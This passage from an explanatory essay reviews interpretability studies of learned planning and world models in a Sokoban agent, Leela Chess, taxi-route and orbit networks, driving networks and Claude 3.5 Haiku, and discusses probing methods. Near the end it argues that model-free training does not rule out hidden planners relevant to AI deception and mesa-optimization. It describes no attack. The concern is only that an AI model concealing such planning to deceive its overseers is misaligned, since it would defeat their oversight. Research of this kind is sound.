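A year later, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the mechanism by inspecting the same network's weights. Each of the 32 numbers per square belongs to a *channel*, so the three layers have 96 channels in total. They found that 59 of these hold the plan. For instance, a high value in a "right" channel at some square means that a box on that square will go right. Wiping these 59 channels' memory at each step lowered the agent's success rate by 57.6%, while wiping the other 37 lowered it by 10.5%.

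A simplified example with a single row of squares shows how a plan forms. Suppose a box is on square 2 and its target is on square 6. The agent has to push the box right from squares 2, 3, 4 and 5.

1. The network detects the box and the target, and activates the "right" channel at squares 2 and 5.
2. Some of its weights copy activation in this channel one square to the right, and others copy it one square to the left. Square 3 becomes active from the box's side and square 4 from the target's side, so the route is complete.
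3. If there is a wall on square 4, the network puts a negative value there. The same weights spread that value back along the row to squares 3 and 2, and the route disappears.

When two routes for a box compete, the channels for different directions suppress each other at the square where the routes split, and only the stronger one stays active. In a level with two equally good routes, both were active at first, but one soon suppressed the other. After the experimenters removed the connections between the two channels, both routes stayed active.

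The weights that copy activation one square to the right encode that pushing a box right moves it one square, and the negative values at walls encode that a box cannot move into a wall. Taufeeque and colleagues therefore say that the network has learned part of a transition model, although its training was model-free. This part is substantial because it covers pushes the agent considers but never makes. The agent had trained only on mazes of ten by ten squares, including the outer walls, but after the researchers made the copying weights 1.4 times stronger, it solved a level of 40 by 40.

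The network meets most of the 2024 definition of search because it generates competing partial routes, rejects those that run into obstacles and selects among the rest. Its evaluation of routes is the weak point. The agent receives a small penalty for every step, so a good evaluation would favour short routes, but the channels don't measure length. Shorter routes tend to be selected because they connect a box to its target in fewer ticks, and the experimenters exploited this to make the agent take the longer of two routes.

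Taufeeque and colleagues go further and present the agent as proof that mesa-optimizers exist. Whether it is one depends on how strictly one reads Hubinger and colleagues' requirement that the objective be explicitly represented. The closest thing to an objective in this network is the activation that starts at targets and spreads along routes, and it is mixed up with the plan itself. The label is debatable, but there is good evidence that the network compares possible actions by their consequences. Nobody designed it to do this, and it is the kind of planning that matters for the comforting argument.

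### Chess

In 2024 Jenner and colleagues examined the network from Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess program. The program normally combines its network with an explicit search, but they studied the network alone, choosing a move in a single pass. A probe of the network's activity could predict the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy in positions where the network rated one line of play clearly best. Disturbing the activity at the squares of those future moves also worsened the network's choice far more than disturbing it at most other squares.

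The 92% figure comes from positions chosen for having a clear line, so it does not measure the network's foresight in general. Unlike the Sokoban agents, Leela's network learns to match the choices of a search that applies the exact rules of chess, so its training relies on a transition model outside the network. The result shows that a network can learn to do some of what a search does in one forward pass. Bush and colleagues point out that Jenner and colleagues found look-ahead but did not investigate whether the network plans in a wider sense.

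### Good predictions from a broken map

Other experiments found networks that perform well despite having an incoherent model of the world. In 2024 Vafa and colleagues trained networks on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in New York. The networks almost always predicted a legal next turn, so by the usual test they appeared to have learned the street map.

Vafa and colleagues then tested whether the answers fitted any single map. If two journeys to the same destination have reached the same junction by different routes, a network that has learned the map should allow the same turns from there. It should also be able to tell when two journeys have reached different junctions. The networks often failed these tests. When the experimenters reconstructed a map from the answers, it contained streets that don't exist, some of them running over other streets in impossible directions. When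 they closed 1% of the streets, forcing the networks to make detours, accuracy fell from nearly 100% to 67%.

The same tests gave mixed results for Othello. A network trained on random games had a coherent model of the board, while one trained on championship games did not. A plausible reason is that good players avoid most possible positions, so their games contain little evidence about those positions. The log of a well-regulated room likewise contains little evidence about the conditions its controller prevents.

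Vafa and other colleagues found a similar gap in 2025 with a network they trained on planetary orbits. It predicted the planets' positions accurately, but when they trained it further to report the forces on the planets, its answers implied a nonsensical law of gravity that differed between samples of solar systems.

These networks only had to predict, so their failures do not contradict the theorem of Richens and colleagues, which is about agents that succeed at demanding goals. The failures do make good performance weaker evidence of a usable model, because they appeared after detours, and a planner needs to predict the results of such unusual actions.

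Driving lies somewhere between these cases. In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026), experimenters altered driving networks' internal representations of another vehicle so that it overlapped with the network's own vehicle. The networks often changed their plans in response, and often returned to a sensible plan when the experimenters corrected the false prediction. But sometimes the plan stayed close to the right path even though the predictions about other vehicles were poor. The experimenters conclude that planning well does not always require precise predictions. This would be expected if the networks work partly by feedback, because a driver who keeps looking can correct many mistakes in time.

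### Language models

According to Zhu, language models can learn something about the consequences of actions from predicting the next word, because their training text is full of descriptions of what people did and what happened next.

In 2025 Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic found evidence of short-range planning in the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku when it writes rhyming verse. Before the model began a new line, its activity contained a candidate for the rhyming word at the line's end. When the researchers suppressed the candidate, the model wrote a line with a different ending, and when they inserted another word, it wrote a line that led up to that word. The model evidently works towards a chosen ending, but the example involves no prediction of how an outside world would respond. Taufeeque and colleagues note that explanations of this kind hold only for the prompt studied, whereas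 their own analysis of the Sokoban weights applies to every input.

*World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition* (2026) cites several studies in which language models acting over many steps planned substantially worse as tasks grew more complex. It investigates whether the model's record of the state of its world decays before planning fails. If so, that would suggest that the model depends on the record, though an overloaded memory could also cause both the decay and the failures.

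### What each kind of test can prove

Decoding, intervention and behavioural tests answer different questions, and each can mislead in its own way.

Decoding shows only that information is present, and even that can overstate what the network represents if the probe computes some of it. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* addresses this problem with an experiment that decodes an agent's plan before and after it reasons in writing.

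The decoder in this 2026 evaluation has to produce the whole plan at once. If it produced one move at a time, it could work out later moves from earlier ones, and the experimenters would be measuring the decoder's planning as well as the agent's. Probes can also pick up channels that merely accompany the plan. Taufeeque and colleagues found such channels in the probes for the Sokoban agent. Changing the plan's own channels for box pushes redirected the agent slightly more often than intervening with the best probe did (86.3% against 82.5%).

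A failed probe is weak evidence that a network lacks some information, because the information may be there in a form the probe can't detect. Linear probes failed on the Othello network when they were trained to classify each piece as black or white. In 2023 Nanda and colleagues showed that they worked well when trained to classify each piece by whether it belonged to the player about to move.

Intervention can show that a network uses the information, but again a failed intervention is harder to interpret. Taufeeque and colleagues altered the plan only at the square where a box stood, and suggest that the network sometimes malfunctioned because its activity for the other squares still contradicted the change. A successful intervention shows that the altered activity steers behaviour, but a stored intention could have the same effect even if the network never compared alternatives to form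 it. Establishing search requires finding the alternatives and the process that selects among them, as the 2025 analysis of the weights did.

Behavioural tests need no access to the network's interior, and they are the only ones of the three that check whether its knowledge is consistent across many situations. In the taxi networks, probing one junction at a time could succeed even though the map as a whole was impossible. But behaviour alone cannot distinguish a planner from a large enough table of answers, and this also limits attempts to extract a transition model from an agent's choices.

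### Repeated computation and the plain feedback rule

The Sokoban agent's design made planning possible because the agent could repeat the same local calculation many times before moving, on a memory with the same layout as the maze. The agent that Taufeeque and colleagues trained solved 4.7% more levels when it was given six additional steps to compute before its first move. It had also learned to gain time to compute by walking in circles at the start of some levels, and its decoded plan changed 60% faster during these circles than at other times.

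Bush and colleagues also trained an agent that ran its nine layers only once per move. It solved 94.2% of new levels, and they found the same kind of plan in it, so repetition within a move was not essential. They found signs of plans even in a network with no memory between moves, which passes each position through 24 blocks of layers. Its plan for the boxes became clearer up to about the tenth block, and its plan for the agent's own steps up to about the sixteenth. All these networks perform a long chain of calculations, through repeated ticks, successive layers or successive moves. None of the experiments shows that the chain caused the planning, and Bush and colleagues list the role of architecture among the open questions.

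The task probably mattered as much. In Sokoban a wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable, so training rewards a network for working out the consequences of a push before making it. Bush and colleagues also trained the same type of agent on a simplified Pac-Man, in which ghosts chase the player, and found little sign of the map of future steps that the Sokoban agent had. They could decode only where the agent would go in the next 16 steps, and they call the results very preliminary.

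A plain feedback rule has no way to plan, and nothing in its task rewards planning. The rule *u* = −*Kx* turns one reading into one action with a single multiplication. An integrator repeats its calculation for as long as it runs, but it stores only one running total, which cannot hold two candidate actions and their predicted results. The Sokoban findings therefore give no reason to suspect a hidden planner in a thermostat or in the handle-and-cursor tracking loop.

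These findings undermine the comforting argument about deception when it rests on how a network was trained. The Sokoban agent's training was model-free, yet the agent learned to compare routes. Showing that a particular network contains only feedback rules requires examining that network, which is hard even for networks much smaller than language models. The Sokoban network has about 1.3 million parameters, and Taufeeque and colleagues inspected all 96 of its channels but could not say what 21 of them do.
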